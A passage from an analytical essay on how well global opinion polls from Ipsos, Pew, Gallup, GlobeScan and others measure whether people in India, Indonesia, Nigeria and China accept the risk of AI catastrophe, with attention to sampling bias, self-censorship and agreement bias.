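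The same calculation for 11 richer countries gives an average difference of eight points. In the United States, where Ipsos used a panel recruited by random sampling, the difference is only three. So who answered the Google poll probably accounts for between 13 and 21 points of the optimism it found in India.

The KPMG and Pew surveys also produced figures for India that cannot describe the same population. KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study led by the University of Melbourne, surveyed more than 48,000 members of online research panels in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. According to KPMG's summary for India, 86% of respondents there had experienced or seen benefits from using AI, 90% accepted or approved of it, and 22% believed that its risks outweighed its benefits. Pew, which began interviewing in January 2025, found that only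 46% of Indian adults had heard even a little about AI, so 86% of all Indian adults could hardly have noticed its benefits.

Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that people in emerging economies were more trusting and accepting of AI even after the researchers controlled for age and education, with China, India and Nigeria among the six countries where the pattern was strongest. This is good evidence that a young graduate in Lagos is more hopeful about AI than a young graduate in Lyon. But the controls only compare panel members with one another, so they don't show what people outside the panels think, such as farmers without smartphones.

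### Indonesia

Ipsos interviews about 500 Indonesians aged 21 to 74, all of them online. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of more than four points. In the spring of 2025, 91% of them said they had a good understanding of what AI is, the highest share in any of the 30 countries surveyed. Pew interviewed Indonesians in person in the same months and found that 43% had heard nothing at all about AI and 18% had heard a lot.

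Lack of internet access can explain only part of this. DataReportal estimates that about 75% of Indonesians were online in early 2025, with some 70 million offline. If every offline adult had heard nothing about AI, that would explain roughly 25 of the 43 points. The other 18 points would have to be internet users, about a quarter of all Indonesians online. Ipsos's panel contains hardly anyone like them. People who join survey panels evidently differ from ordinary internet users as well as from people offline.

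This makes Indonesia's 85% on benefits, the highest of the 30 countries, the least dependable national figure in the table above. It affects a world total less than India's figure does because Indonesia has about a fifth as many adults.

### Nigeria

Ipsos does not include Nigeria in its AI Monitor, but it has surveyed Nigerians for Google. It used its own panels, other firms' panels and river sampling, which recruits people through links and advertisements while they browse other websites. Nobody can calculate the chance that a given Nigerian would end up in such a sample. The sample also excludes anyone offline. DataReportal estimated that 55% of the country, or nearly 130 million people, was offline at the start of 2025.

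Of the Nigerian respondents, 88% had used an AI tool in the previous year, 81% were very interested in learning about AI (compared with 19% in the United States) and 80% were excited or mostly excited about its possibilities. In Pew's poll, by contrast, only 17% of Nigerian adults had heard a lot about AI, 44% had heard a little and 32% had heard nothing. Splitting Pew's middle group evenly, as for India, gives an excited share of 48% among those who answered. That is 32 points below the other poll, a gap 24 points larger than in the richer countries.

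Public First's June 2026 poll covered India, Indonesia and Nigeria but not China, and Nigerians were again the most positive. According to GZERO Media, the poll reached more than 18,000 people, or about 1,200 per country on average.

Face-to-face surveys have gaps too. In Nigeria they commonly leave out districts that are too dangerous for interviewers, and everywhere they miss people who are never at home or who refuse. In Pew's surveys, Indians and Indonesians aged 50 and over were less likely than those under 35 to answer when asked how much they had heard about AI. Still, interviewers who visit homes can reach people without phones, so Pew's figures are the better estimates of what all adults think in India, Indonesia and Nigeria. Pew's samples also help show which way online polls err. In the countries Pew surveyed, people who were online almost constantly were more likely than others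 to be mainly excited about AI, while people with less education were generally more concerned than excited.

Nigerian adults make up about 2% of the world's adults, so an error of 30 points there would shift a world total weighted by adult population by only 0.6 points. The error would matter more for the claim that Africans, or the poor, are keen on AI, because Nigeria is often used as the example. Gallup's 2026 World Poll may provide a better test, since it asks about AI in more than 140 countries. However, Lau and Nugroho warn in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that a question that is clear in one country can confuse people in another.

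### China

China has the largest weight of any country but the weakest evidence. Ipsos interviews about 1,000 people online on the mainland, none older than 74, and KPMG also used online panels there. Independent polling is difficult for foreign organisations because Chinese rules require them to work through licensed local firms and get approval for social surveys. DataReportal estimated that 22% of the population, or about 310 million people, was offline in early 2025, many of them old or rural, though other sources give a much lower number.

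An online sample is less misleading in China than in India because a smaller share of people are offline. But the lack of a Pew figure to check against matters, because in the six other middle-income countries Ipsos's benefits figure exceeded Pew's excitement figure by 46 to 71 points. If the same held in China, where 83% saw more benefits than drawbacks in the earlier Ipsos poll, only 12% to 37% would be more excited than concerned. Even at 37%, at most 3% of people in China could be mainly concerned for excitement to have the 34-point lead it needs there to outweigh concern overall. This is a guess from other countries, and China may not follow them, but it suggests that a high Ipsos score could coexist with mixed feelings about AI there too.

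### Whether people in China say what they think

People in an authoritarian state may give safe answers, so even a perfect sample there might mislead. Researchers test for this with a list experiment, which hides each person's answer even from the researchers. They randomly divide respondents into two groups. One group sees, say, four harmless statements and reports only how many are true for them. The other group sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as a statement of support for the government. Because the groups differ only by chance, the difference between their average counts estimates the share who agree with the sensitive statement. If the first group averages 2.0 and the second 2.6, about 60% agree.

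Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg (2019), in *Self-censorship of regime support in authoritarian states*, ran four list experiments in an online survey in China, using standard measures of support for the regime. For each measure, support was 24.5 to 26.5 percentage points higher when people were asked directly than when it was estimated from the list. The survey had no interviewer, so politeness towards one cannot explain the gap. In *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick (2024) found that support for the Communist Party was above 90% when people were asked directly and between about 50% and 70% in list experiments. They regard even the lower figures as upper bounds, since some people may distrust the list as well.

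List experiments have their own weaknesses. The estimate is noisy because it is the difference between two averages. With 1,000 people divided in half, and counts that typically vary by about one statement, the margin of error is around 12 points either way. Someone for whom all five statements are true would reveal this by answering "five", so they may answer "four" instead. People who skim the longer list may also undercount. Both kinds of undercounting lower the estimate, so part of a 25-point gap could come from the method rather than from fear.

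There is some reason to think Chinese respondents might hide their views on AI. The Chinese government treats AI as a national priority, so a cautious person might feel that criticising AI amounts to criticising policy. People who answer through a panel account may also suspect that their answers can be traced.

For the questions that pollsters have actually asked, the reasons to doubt that Chinese respondents conceal their views seem stronger than the reasons to suspect it. Ipsos asks whether products that use AI do more good than harm, which is a much less sensitive question than whether the Communist Party deserves support. The Chinese government regulates AI and discusses its dangers in public, so worrying about it is not a dissident position. People who have much less to fear from their governments also gave similar answers. In 2026, 77% of Chinese respondents agreed that AI's potential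 benefits for society far outweigh its environmental costs, as did 71% of Indians and 69% of Thais, according to Ipsos. In 2025, Indonesians were as positive about AI products as the Chinese had been in the earlier poll. Concealment isn't needed to explain the Chinese results, and 25 points is best taken as the upper limit on how much it could distort them.

Answers to a question about catastrophe would be harder to trust. When a government wants its companies to lead in AI, asking its citizens whether developers should be stopped from building superintelligence is much closer to asking whether they oppose the state. We would learn more from a list experiment on that question than from another thousand direct interviews about useful products.

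### Politeness and the habit of agreeing

Interviewers can also affect answers, which is more of a problem for Pew's face-to-face surveys than for the online ones. Survey researchers use the term courtesy bias for people's tendency to give answers they think will please the interviewer or spare both sides embarrassment. Someone who associates a well-dressed stranger carrying a tablet with progress may feel that it would be rude to criticize AI. In Pew's 2025 survey, 89% of Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, although fewer than half had heard anything about the technology. Politeness may well have contributed to that figure, as may national pride. If courtesy makes answers about AI more favorable, true enthusiasm is even lower than Pew found, so courtesy cannot explain why Pew found less enthusiasm than the online polls did.

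Agreement bias is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. The survey methodologists Jon Krosnick and Stanley Presser (2010), in *Question and Questionnaire Design*, report that across ten studies an average of 52% of people agreed with a statement while only 42% disagreed with its opposite, though the two figures should be equal. This bias can occur without an interviewer. It affects Ipsos much more than Pew because Ipsos asks people to agree or disagree with statements, whereas Pew asks them to choose among three feelings.

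Indian respondents to the AI Monitor seem to agree readily with the statements they are given. In 2026, 79% were excited by AI products and 63% were nervous about them, 80% trusted AI not to discriminate, 74% trusted companies that use AI to protect their data, and 67% used AI tools even when they did not fully trust them. A person can consistently hold all of these views, but a pair of statements in the 2025 edition gives a better hint. Indians were about as likely to trust AI not to show bias (67%) as to trust people not to (66%), while the figures in the average country were 54% and 45%. Either Indians think unusually well of both people and machines, or some of them agree with whatever they read. If the second explanation is right, it inflates nervousness as well as optimism, and the 63% who were nervous should be discounted as much as the optimistic answers.

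### How far these errors move the world total

Suppose that 60% of all Indian adults, and not 80%, see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products. This is close to what the comparison with Pew suggests. India has about 27% of the adults in Ipsos's countries, so the total falls by

0.27 × 20 = 5.4 points

or nearly six if children count towards the weights. In Ipsos's own average, where India is one country among 32, the same mistake would cost 20/32, or 0.6 points. Population weighting makes it about nine times as important.

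China's weight is 30%, so an overstatement of 25 points there, the most that the list experiments would support, would take away another 7.5 points. Agreement bias might account for about five everywhere, if the true share lies halfway between the 52% and the 42% in Krosnick and Presser's average. Subtracting all three from 71% gives

71 − 5.4 − 7.5 − 5 = 53%

This sum is pessimistic because the Chinese figure is an upper limit and the corrections overlap. A cautious person who agrees with everything would appear under two of them. But the sum doesn't adjust for the skewed samples in Indonesia, Brazil, Mexico and other middle-income countries, or for rural and offline people in China.

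If 53% of people in Ipsos's countries see more benefits than drawbacks in AI, a world majority requires about 45% of people elsewhere to agree, rather than about 13%. Those people include most of Africa and large parts of South Asia, where pluralities in the 2021 World Risk Poll expected AI to do more harm than good, so the share could plausibly fall below 45%.

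## What people in the most populous countries say about AI disaster

Better sampling would show more accurately how many Indians or Nigerians like AI products, but not what chance of catastrophe they would accept in return. Suppose someone values what advanced AI could bring her at *B* and would count a catastrophe as a loss of *L*. If she weighs each by its probability, she will accept a chance *p* of catastrophe only when *p* is below *B* / (*B* + *L*). A pollster who asks her about products learns at most that *B* is greater than zero. She would accept any chance below 1% if *L* is 99 times *B*, or below 0.01% if *L* is 9,999 times *B*, and in both cases she can truthfully tell Ipsos that AI has more benefits than drawbacks. Pessimistic answers don't show what risk people would accept either. Pew Research Center found in 2026 that people in 34 of 37 countries tended to expect AI to reduce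 the number of jobs, but someone can expect layoffs and still dismiss the idea of extinction.

### How serious young people think the dangers are

The research firm GlobeScan came closer in July and August 2025, when it surveyed 31,960 people online in 33 countries and territories. It asked them to rate each item on a list of "possible global problems", including "the dangers of artificial intelligence", on a four-point scale from very serious to not at all serious. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* reports how many Gen Z respondents, roughly those born after 1996, called the dangers of AI very serious.

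The share was 40% in India, 39% in Indonesia, 28% in Nigeria and 13% in China. Young Americans tied with young Indians for the highest share, at 40%, while France was at 18% and Japan at 12%. These results do not fit the usual contrast between a worried West and a hopeful rest of the world. The widest gap among the large countries is between India and China, which have the most weight in any population-weighted total.

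Very roughly, India has 275 million adults in this age group, China 180 million, Indonesia 50 million and Nigeria 45 million. Weighting the four results by these numbers gives

(40 × 275 + 13 × 180 + 39 × 50 + 28 × 45) / 550 = 30

or 30%, which happens to be the figure for young Britons. So the young internet users of the four countries, taken together, are about as alarmed as those of a rich country whose people often tell pollsters that they worry about AI.

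GlobeScan did not specify which dangers its survey item covers. A respondent might think of deepfakes, unemployment or the end of the world, and GlobeScan's own commentary focuses on jobs. Calling something a serious problem also doesn't mean rejecting it, since most people would call road deaths a serious problem but still drive.

China's 13% also counts only the strongest of four answers, so it is weak evidence that young Chinese are unworried. Another 60 or 70% could have answered "somewhat serious". The tendency to avoid the ends of a rating scale varies by country, which may have lowered the Chinese and Japanese figures, although Italy's was also 13%. Chance can't explain the 27-point difference between India and China. GlobeScan surveyed about 970 people per market, and if a quarter of them belonged to Gen Z, each national figure has a margin of error of about six points.

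Older adults may be less alarmed. Pew found that people under 35 in India and Indonesia were more likely than those over 50 to expect AI to cost jobs, partly because older people in some countries more often said they were unsure.

### Hope and the fear of losing control in one poll

According to GZERO Media, just over a third of respondents in Public First's 15-country poll of June 2026 ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, which put it ahead of immigration and energy security. Loss of human control over advanced systems was one of the most common fears, along with unemployment and misuse, and many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control".

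Public First's poll included Nigerians, who were the most hopeful about AI's effect on society. But its published figures on fear, including descriptions of AI takeovers, combine all 15 countries, eight of which are rich. The results are evidence that widespread hope and fear of losing control can appear in one survey, but they do not show how many Nigerians, Indians or Indonesians have both.

The question behind the hopeful results doesn't capture risks that respondents consider less likely than a good outcome. Public First asked whether AI would make things better or worse for respondents themselves, for society and for the next generation, according to *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) in POLITICO. Someone who thinks AI has a 90% chance of curing diseases and a 10% chance of killing everyone can honestly answer "better", since that is the more likely outcome.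 Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who puts the chance of extinction above 10%, might give that answer too.

The part about the next generation is the most relevant to long-term danger. Americans were most pessimistic about society as a whole, which 40% expected AI to make worse and 31% to make better. In 2026, Americans who expected AI to improve their own lives still outnumbered those who expected the opposite by five points. For the next generation, pessimists led by four points, after trailing by ten in 2024. Dahlkamp reports a widespread and persistent belief in India that AI will be good for society. It would be useful to know separately how Indians see their grandchildren's prospects.

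The poll also found that people trusted AI models from their own country most, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*. Most of the leading AI developers are American or Chinese, so an Indonesian who has high hopes for AI may still object to a company in San Francisco risking a catastrophe on her behalf.

People's answers also depend on which kind of AI they have in mind. Ipsos asked people in 16 countries, including India, about their confidence in different kinds. Policy Magazine's *Ipsos Global Survey* reports that 51% had confidence in "narrow" AI (systems with a single task, such as translation or spam filtering), and that confidence dropped when people heard the terms "artificial general intelligence" or "super intelligence". The critics' argument concerns general and superintelligent AI, which frontier developers say they are trying to build. A survey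 that lets people picture a translation app will therefore overstate their comfort with such systems.

### What students in Beijing said about extinction

One survey in China asked about extinction by name. In April 2024, two researchers affiliated with Peking University questioned 518 students there and 510 at Tsinghua University, the country's two most prestigious universities. Students rated misaligned AI last among possible causes of human extinction, below nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics, according to *Survey*, the researchers' Jamestown Foundation article on how elite Chinese students feel about the risks of AI.

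These students know more about AI than almost anyone else in China, so ignorance is a poor explanation for their calm. But the question only ranked the dangers, and one that comes last of five can still be far too large. Americans also rank AI low. When YouGov asked them in 2023 to pick up to three likely causes of extinction, 55% picked nuclear war, 38% climate change and 17% AI or robots, but these answers don't show that Americans approve of building superintelligence.

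The students' other answers showed more concern. Among harms from AI itself, they ranked existential risk third, behind surveillance and misinformation and ahead of inequality. About 61% thought that AI would not be developed safely unless China and the United States cooperated, and 85% wanted the Chinese government to regulate it. The question on general worry used the wording of an American poll in which 72% of adults worried little or not at all. Jamestown Foundation reports that the students leaned the same way but less strongly, so they were, if anything, a little more worried than the American public, though comparing students with all adults tells us little.

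The survey is two and a half years old, and 1,028 students at two universities cannot stand in for 1,140 million adults.

### Safety against innovation in China and India

In a stronger study, reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) ran a conjoint experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in seven countries, including about 2,000 each in China and India. Conjoint experiments measure preferences by making people choose between packages. The panel company Dynata recruited the participants and matched each national sample to the population by age, gender and education.

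Respondents first read a balanced account of AI's benefits and risks in either the workplace, policing or warfare. They then chose between two invented proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal aimed at either innovation or safety, left control to either government or companies, and worked at either the national or the international level. A computer varied these features at random, which made it possible to measure how much each one changed a proposal's chance of being picked.

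Across all seven countries, aiming at safety raised the chance that a proposal was chosen by 12 percentage points. The average proposal in a two-way choice wins half the time, so proposals aimed at safety won about 56% of their contests and those aimed at innovation about 44%. This gap understates the preference for safety over innovation, because some pairs didn't compare the two. If the computer set each aim independently, both proposals had the same aim in half the pairs. In the other half, safety must have won about 62% of the time, since the average of 50% and 62% is 56%.

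Respondents in India had a modest preference for safety. Chinese respondents also leaned towards safety, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). If they were in fact indifferent, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about seven times in 100. Britain, Germany and the United States had the strongest preferences for safety. The reply from world opinion is therefore right that India and China care less about safety, relative to innovation, than those three countries do, but neither India nor China preferred innovation.

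The Indian figure may be too low because online panels in India contain too many well-educated people with high incomes and professional jobs, who favoured safety less strongly than others did. Other errors could run in the opposite direction, since support for regulating AI at all rose with education and with knowledge of AI.

Chinese respondents were among the strongest supporters of regulation and preferred government control to company control. Indians had no clear preference between the two. The Chinese result gives limited support to critics who object to private firms making the decision about AI risk, although many Chinese respondents would presumably want their own government to decide, rather than a global vote.

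This may also explain why people in these countries accept AI so readily. According to Melbourne Business School, people in emerging economies were more likely than those in rich countries to consider existing regulation and safeguards adequate. People who think the authorities have a danger under control are accepting what they see as a small danger. This doesn't show whether they would accept a large one, and they might answer differently if they knew of Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

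Still, Lundgren and Tallberg did not ask about superintelligence, and "safety" in the workplace can mean fewer accidents with robots. They also did not specify how much innovation would be lost or how much risk would fall, so their experiment cannot show how much innovation people would give up for a given reduction in risk.

### Where pollsters have asked about extinction

By August 2025, Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, an inventory of surveys, listed questions about how likely AI is to cause extinction in only two countries. Questions about concern over catastrophe covered ten countries, as did questions about superintelligence and loss of control. Average agreement was 28% for questions about extinction, 49% for catastrophe, and 62% for superintelligence and loss of control, so the wording can double the reported figure.

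The American results show how hard it is to infer from people's fear of AI disaster that they reject the risk. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June 2026, in which 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. Only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Perhaps these voters accept the risk, see no way to vote against it, or have never thought about what their answer implies.

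Other questions err in the opposite direction by asking about safety measures without mentioning any tradeoffs. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely US voters, 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. Almost anyone would want an off switch with no downsides, so the figure would be more informative if the question had said what people must give up to get one.

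GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of opinion research that draws heavily on Britain and the United States, warns against generalising from it to other parts of the world, so such findings may not apply to the four countries.

*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) came closer to measuring a trade-off, in a survey of 1,100 people in Germany. They imagined AI in ten years' time and rated statements for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value, on scales from −100% to +100%. The statement that AI "can no longer be controlled by humans" averaged +18% for likelihood, +57% for risk, −24% for benefit and −46% for value. On average, respondents thought it more likely than not that AI would escape human control within a decade, and they disliked the idea. But separate ratings of this outcome do not measure the trade-off that matters, which is between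 the benefits of developing AI at all and the chance that it ends up uncontrolled.

A questionnaire for American voters offers, perhaps by accident, a better way to put bounds on a person's Faust parameter, the highest chance of extinction she would accept. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) asked respondents to show on a slider from 0% to 100% how likely AI was to cause human extinction "in the next decade or two", and later asked whether society should accelerate AI progress, maintain its current rate, slow it down or pause it indefinitely. If a respondent chose 10% and wanted to maintain the current rate, her parameter is at least 10%. If she chose 2% and wanted an indefinite pause because of that danger, it is below 2%. Wanting to slow down is harder to interpret, since slower development may itself reduce the danger.

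This method has two weaknesses. The slider starts at zero, so hurried respondents will leave it there, and someone might want a pause to protect jobs. Even so, we would learn more about the risk-averse majority by asking the same two questions in Hindi, Bahasa Indonesia, Hausa and Mandarin than we have from every survey of AI products so far.

### The question that would settle it

A direct question would state both the chance and the benefit. For example:

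> Suppose that continuing to develop the most advanced AI has a 1 in 100 chance of killing almost everyone within 30 years. If that does not happen, your family's income will double and doctors will be able to cure most cancers. If development stops, people will keep the AI they have now. Should it continue?

Health economists have long used a similar question, called the standard gamble. They ask a patient to choose between living with an illness and taking a treatment that will either cure her or kill her at once, and they change the odds until she has no preference between the two. The main difference in the AI version is that the bad outcome would kill everyone.

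To find the Faust parameter of a whole country, pollsters could randomly divide the sample into groups and give each a different chance of catastrophe, such as 0, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 10%. If 60% said yes at 1% and 45% at 5%, support would fall to one half at a little under 4%. With 500 people per group, each share would have a margin of error of about four points. The group at zero is a check. If as many people said yes at 10% as at zero, respondents would not be paying attention to the number. This could well happen, because people handle small probabilities badly.

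Varying the stated chance of catastrophe in a poll also avoids having to decide which expert is right. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports AI researchers' answers to three versions of a question about the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median estimate was 5% for two versions and 10% for the one that asked specifically about failing to control AI. Using only one of these numbers in a poll would partly determine its result. If support fell to one half at a 4% chance, for example, the critics would have a majority at a true danger of 10% but not at 1%.

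Surveys should also vary the stated benefit, since a villager without a clinic nearby may answer differently if the benefit is medicine rather than faster software. They should include the option of slower development with later benefits, because racing and stopping are not the only choices. That option might well be the most popular, leaving no majority either for accepting the risk or for giving up the benefits.

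No public survey in China, India, Indonesia or Nigeria seems to have asked this question, and no survey elsewhere seems to have asked it in full. The closest in form is an Ipsos question on whether AI's possible benefits outweigh its environmental costs. The Social Science Research Council reports that an average of 39% of respondents disagreed that they do, with disagreement more common in English-speaking countries and Western Europe. Ipsos also asked the question in China and India, so pollsters evidently can ask people there to weigh costs against benefits. But it covered only environmental costs and did not state their size or probability.

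The Global Dialogues might be a way to poll people in these countries about AI disaster. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, uses them to question people around the world about AI every two months. Its *How the World Lives with AI* describes seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, covering how they use AI, whether they trust it and how it is changing their lives. The eighth round was about sharing the wealth that AI creates, according to the organisation's *Built on Shared Knowledge*. But the samples are small, with about 1,000 participants in one round, an average of 14 per country. Even if the organisers recruited in exact proportion to adult population, India would have about 180 of them, with a margin of error of seven points, and Nigeria about 20.

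### Neither majority

The surveys that come closest to the question each cover a different part of the roughly 2.5 billion adults in the four countries.

| What respondents judged | Who answered in the four countries | Share of the four countries' adults |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the dangers of AI are "very serious" (GlobeScan) | Gen Z internet users in all four | about 22% belong to that generation, fewer are online |
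| Whether AI will make society better or worse (Public First) | people in India, Indonesia and Nigeria | 54% live there |
| Safety against innovation in regulation (Lundgren and Tallberg) | online panels in China and India | 87% live there |
| Likely causes of human extinction (Jamestown Foundation) | students at two universities in Beijing | almost none |
| Whether to accept a stated chance of catastrophe for a stated benefit | nobody | none |

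There is little evidence on the questions closest to the moral dispute. The only question about extinction reached 1,028 people in one city, and their answers don't show how much risk they would accept.

These data do not show that most people reject the risk of AI catastrophe, or that most accept it. Few young Chinese call the dangers very serious, and Chinese adults have no clear preference for safety over innovation. Those who cite the hopeful majority can point to these results, but people who think the danger is slight have not thereby agreed to accept a serious risk. Critics can point to young Indians, who are as alarmed as young Americans, and to the modest Indian preference for safety, but neither result shows that Indians reject the risk.

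Most people anywhere would probably turn down a one-in-ten chance of everyone dying, even in exchange for much better medicine. The critics may well be right to guess this, but they cannot yet claim that more than half of the world's adults have said it.

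## How much respondents know about AI, and whether they have settled opinions

In 2025, many adults in India, Indonesia and Nigeria did not know that AI existed, so they could not accept or refuse a risk from it.

### Who has heard of AI

Pew's interviewers first explained in one sentence that AI "is designed to learn tasks that humans typically do", such as recognising speech or pictures. They then asked respondents whether they had heard or read a lot, a little or nothing at all about it. Poushter and colleagues report the results.

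| Adults, 2025 | A lot | A little | Nothing at all | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 14% | 32% | 35% | 19% |
| Indonesia | 18% | 36% | 43% | 3% |
| Nigeria | 17% | 44% | 32% | 6% |
| Kenya | 12% | 36% | 49% | 4% |
| United States | 47% | 48% | 5% | 0% |

In India, 19% of respondents gave no answer; Turkey was next, with 7%. Some of these Indians may have been embarrassed to admit that they had not heard of AI. The number of Indian adults who had heard nothing about AI was between about 360 million, if none of those who gave no answer belong in that group, and about 560 million, if all of them do.

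People in richer countries were more likely to have heard a lot about AI, with a correlation of 0.81 between a country's GDP per capita and the share who had. Younger people were also more likely to have heard a lot. In Indonesia, 28% of those under 35 had, compared with 7% of those aged 50 and over. The figures were 19% and 9% in India, and 20% and 9% in Nigeria.

Pew Research Center repeated the question in 2026, and the share who had heard a lot about AI rose in 11 of the 25 countries polled in both years (*Who has heard or read a lot about AI*, 2026). Nigeria's share rose 14 points, one of the largest increases, to about 31%. In Indonesia, the share rose 19 points among young people but did not change among those aged 50 and over. Only 4% had heard a lot in Bangladesh, and about one in ten or fewer in Sri Lanka. Pew also reports that the median share who had heard nothing was 28% across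 18 middle-income countries and 9% in high-income countries.

Figures from 2025 therefore go out of date quickly, at least in Nigeria. They also measure only how much people say they have heard about AI. A student in Lagos who writes her essays with a chatbot can truthfully say that she has heard a lot about AI without having heard that some of the people building it think it could kill everyone. Presumably fewer people know of that danger than know of AI, but these surveys didn't ask about it.

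### The Gallup World Poll of 2026

Gallup tested draft questions about AI in cognitive interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom in late 2025. Interviewers asked people how they understood the questions and arrived at their answers. Lau and Nugroho describe what Gallup learned and changed.

When interviewers asked what AI meant, participants mostly talked about chatbots, and some South Africans used "ChatGPT" to mean all AI. An abstract definition, about computers doing things that usually require human thinking, confused people. Gallup replaced it with a list of uses, such as writing text, making images and answering questions, and named tools that people in each country would know. Pew's definition mentions speech and pictures instead, so the same person could recognise AI in one survey and not in the other.

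Gallup also tried asking whether AI made people more hopeful or more worried about the future, but participants resisted choosing between the two. One Indian woman called herself "70% hopeful and 30% worried". A South African who described ChatGPT as the fifteenth employee of his company also feared that it would "kill us", because it knows people's weaknesses. Gallup therefore decided to ask about each feeling separately.

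The interviews also showed that people who had never used AI could give reasoned answers. One Indian non-user explained that AI tools improve as they receive more training data. Gallup therefore asks its attitude questions of everyone who has heard of AI, whether or not they use it, and skips them for people who haven't. Lau and Nugroho call the results for non-users encouraging, but say that Gallup will keep checking how well this group understands the questions. That caution is sensible because there were only 48 interviews across four countries, or about a dozen in each.

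India is not among the 37 countries covered so far in Diego-Rosell's *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (2026). The full release will cover 140 countries and follow in January 2027, according to Crónica's *Estudio global revela optimismo hacia la IA* (2026).

Poll respondents said whether they expected AI to mostly help or mostly harm people in their country, and whether they expected it to mostly improve or mostly worsen their own daily lives. In China 93% gave the hopeful answer to both questions, as did 91% in Vietnam. In Singapore 83% were hopeful about their own lives and 77% about their country. Cave reports that more than two thirds of respondents in Nigeria expected better daily lives.

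*Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that majorities in 25 countries expected AI to improve their own lives, but majorities in only 18 expected it to be good for their country. The question about the country is more relevant to a danger that people would share, such as a catastrophe.

All of these percentages are of people who had heard of AI. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault 2026) gives a median awareness of 81% across the 37 countries. (Its median of 43% for daily use must be the share who have ever used AI, since 57% never have.) Crónica reports that 81% of Brazilians, 57% of Ecuadorians and only 12% of Malawians knew of AI. Gallup interviewed about 1,000 people in Malawi, so it could ask its attitude questions of only about 120, which gives a margin of error of about nine points. Malawi still counts as much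 as any other country in Gallup's finding that positive feelings led in 34 of 37.

### From the aware to all adults

Suppose that *a* is the share of adults who have heard of AI and *h* is the share of those people who are hopeful. The hopeful share of all adults is then at least

*a* × *h*

For Nigeria, taking two thirds for *h* and Pew's 61% for *a*, that gives

0.61 × 0.67 = 0.41

or about 41%. So "two thirds of Nigerians" in reports of Gallup's poll means two thirds of the Nigerians who know of AI, and they may be a minority of the country.

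The 41% is probably too low by now, because the 61% awareness figure is a year older than Gallup's interviews and awareness in Nigeria has risen. If two thirds of the people who have heard of AI are hopeful, then half of all adults are hopeful once awareness reaches 75%, and awareness in Nigeria may be close to that level.

This correction is much less likely to overturn China's hopeful majority. Because 93% of Chinese adults who have heard of AI are hopeful, more than half of all adults are hopeful as long as awareness exceeds 54%. Even if everybody online had heard of AI and nobody offline had, the hopeful share would be about 73%.

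The average of 72% with positive feelings also shrinks when it is calculated as a share of all adults. In a country with average feelings and median awareness, about 58% of all adults would have heard of AI and felt curious, happy or excited about it, and about 33% would have heard of it and felt worried, sad or angry.

That leaves the people who have not heard of AI. There are three ways to treat them, shown here for Nigeria.

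| Nigerian adults who have not heard of AI | Share expecting better daily lives |
|---|---|
| Left out | 67% |
| Counted as not hopeful | 41% |
| Counted as hopeful | 80% |

The two lower rows are bounds. If all Nigerians knew of AI, the share who were hopeful could be anywhere from 41% to 80%, assuming those who already know of it kept their current views. The range is 39 points wide because 39% of adults had not reported hearing of AI, and a larger sample would not narrow it.

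Excluding people who have never heard of AI assumes that they would divide as the aware do. For a claim about what Nigerians now think, 41% is the right figure, since people who have never heard of AI have no opinion of it yet. The lower bound is therefore the right figure for any claim that a majority is now hopeful.

The same exercise works for India with Pew's question about concern and excitement.

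| The 26% of Indians who gave no answer | Mainly excited | Mainly concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 22% | 26% |
| Counted as not holding the view | 16% | 19% |
| Counted as holding the view | 42% | 45% |

Neither camp would reach half even if every missing answer were added to it. A defender of the reply from world opinion could get a majority, however the missing answers are treated, by counting Indians with mixed feelings as people who accept AI. Excitement and mixed feelings together come to 55% if missing answers count against acceptance, 74% if they are left out and 81% if they count in favour. But this reading is generous, because people with mixed feelings have not agreed.

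Missing answers make up 14% of Pew's population-weighted result for 25 countries, and India accounts for about 10 of those 14 points. Even if every missing answer went to one side, that side would not reach a majority. The mainly concerned would rise from 30% to 44%, or the mainly excited from 15% to 29%.

### Opinions from people who had not heard of AI

Some of the answers are hard to interpret because Pew, unlike Gallup, asked everyone about concern and excitement, including people who had just said they had heard nothing about AI. In Indonesia, 54% said they had heard at least a little about AI, but 95% answered the question, so at least 41% of adults described their feelings about something they had not reported hearing of.

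| Adults, 2025 | Had heard at least a little | Answered the question on feelings | Answered without reporting any awareness, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 46% | 74% | 28% |
| Indonesia | 54% | 95% | 41% |
| Nigeria | 61% | 80% | 19% |
| United States | 95% | 98% | 3% |

At least four in ten Indonesian answers and more than a third of Indian answers came from people who may have known nothing about AI beyond the interviewer's definition.

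The American political scientist Philip Converse called such answers non-attitudes. He studied how people's answers changed when University of Michigan researchers interviewed the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many people switched sides between interviews. If they had been gradually changing their minds, their 1960 answers should have resembled their 1958 answers more than their 1956 ones. But on one question, about whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, the 1960 answers resembled both about equally.

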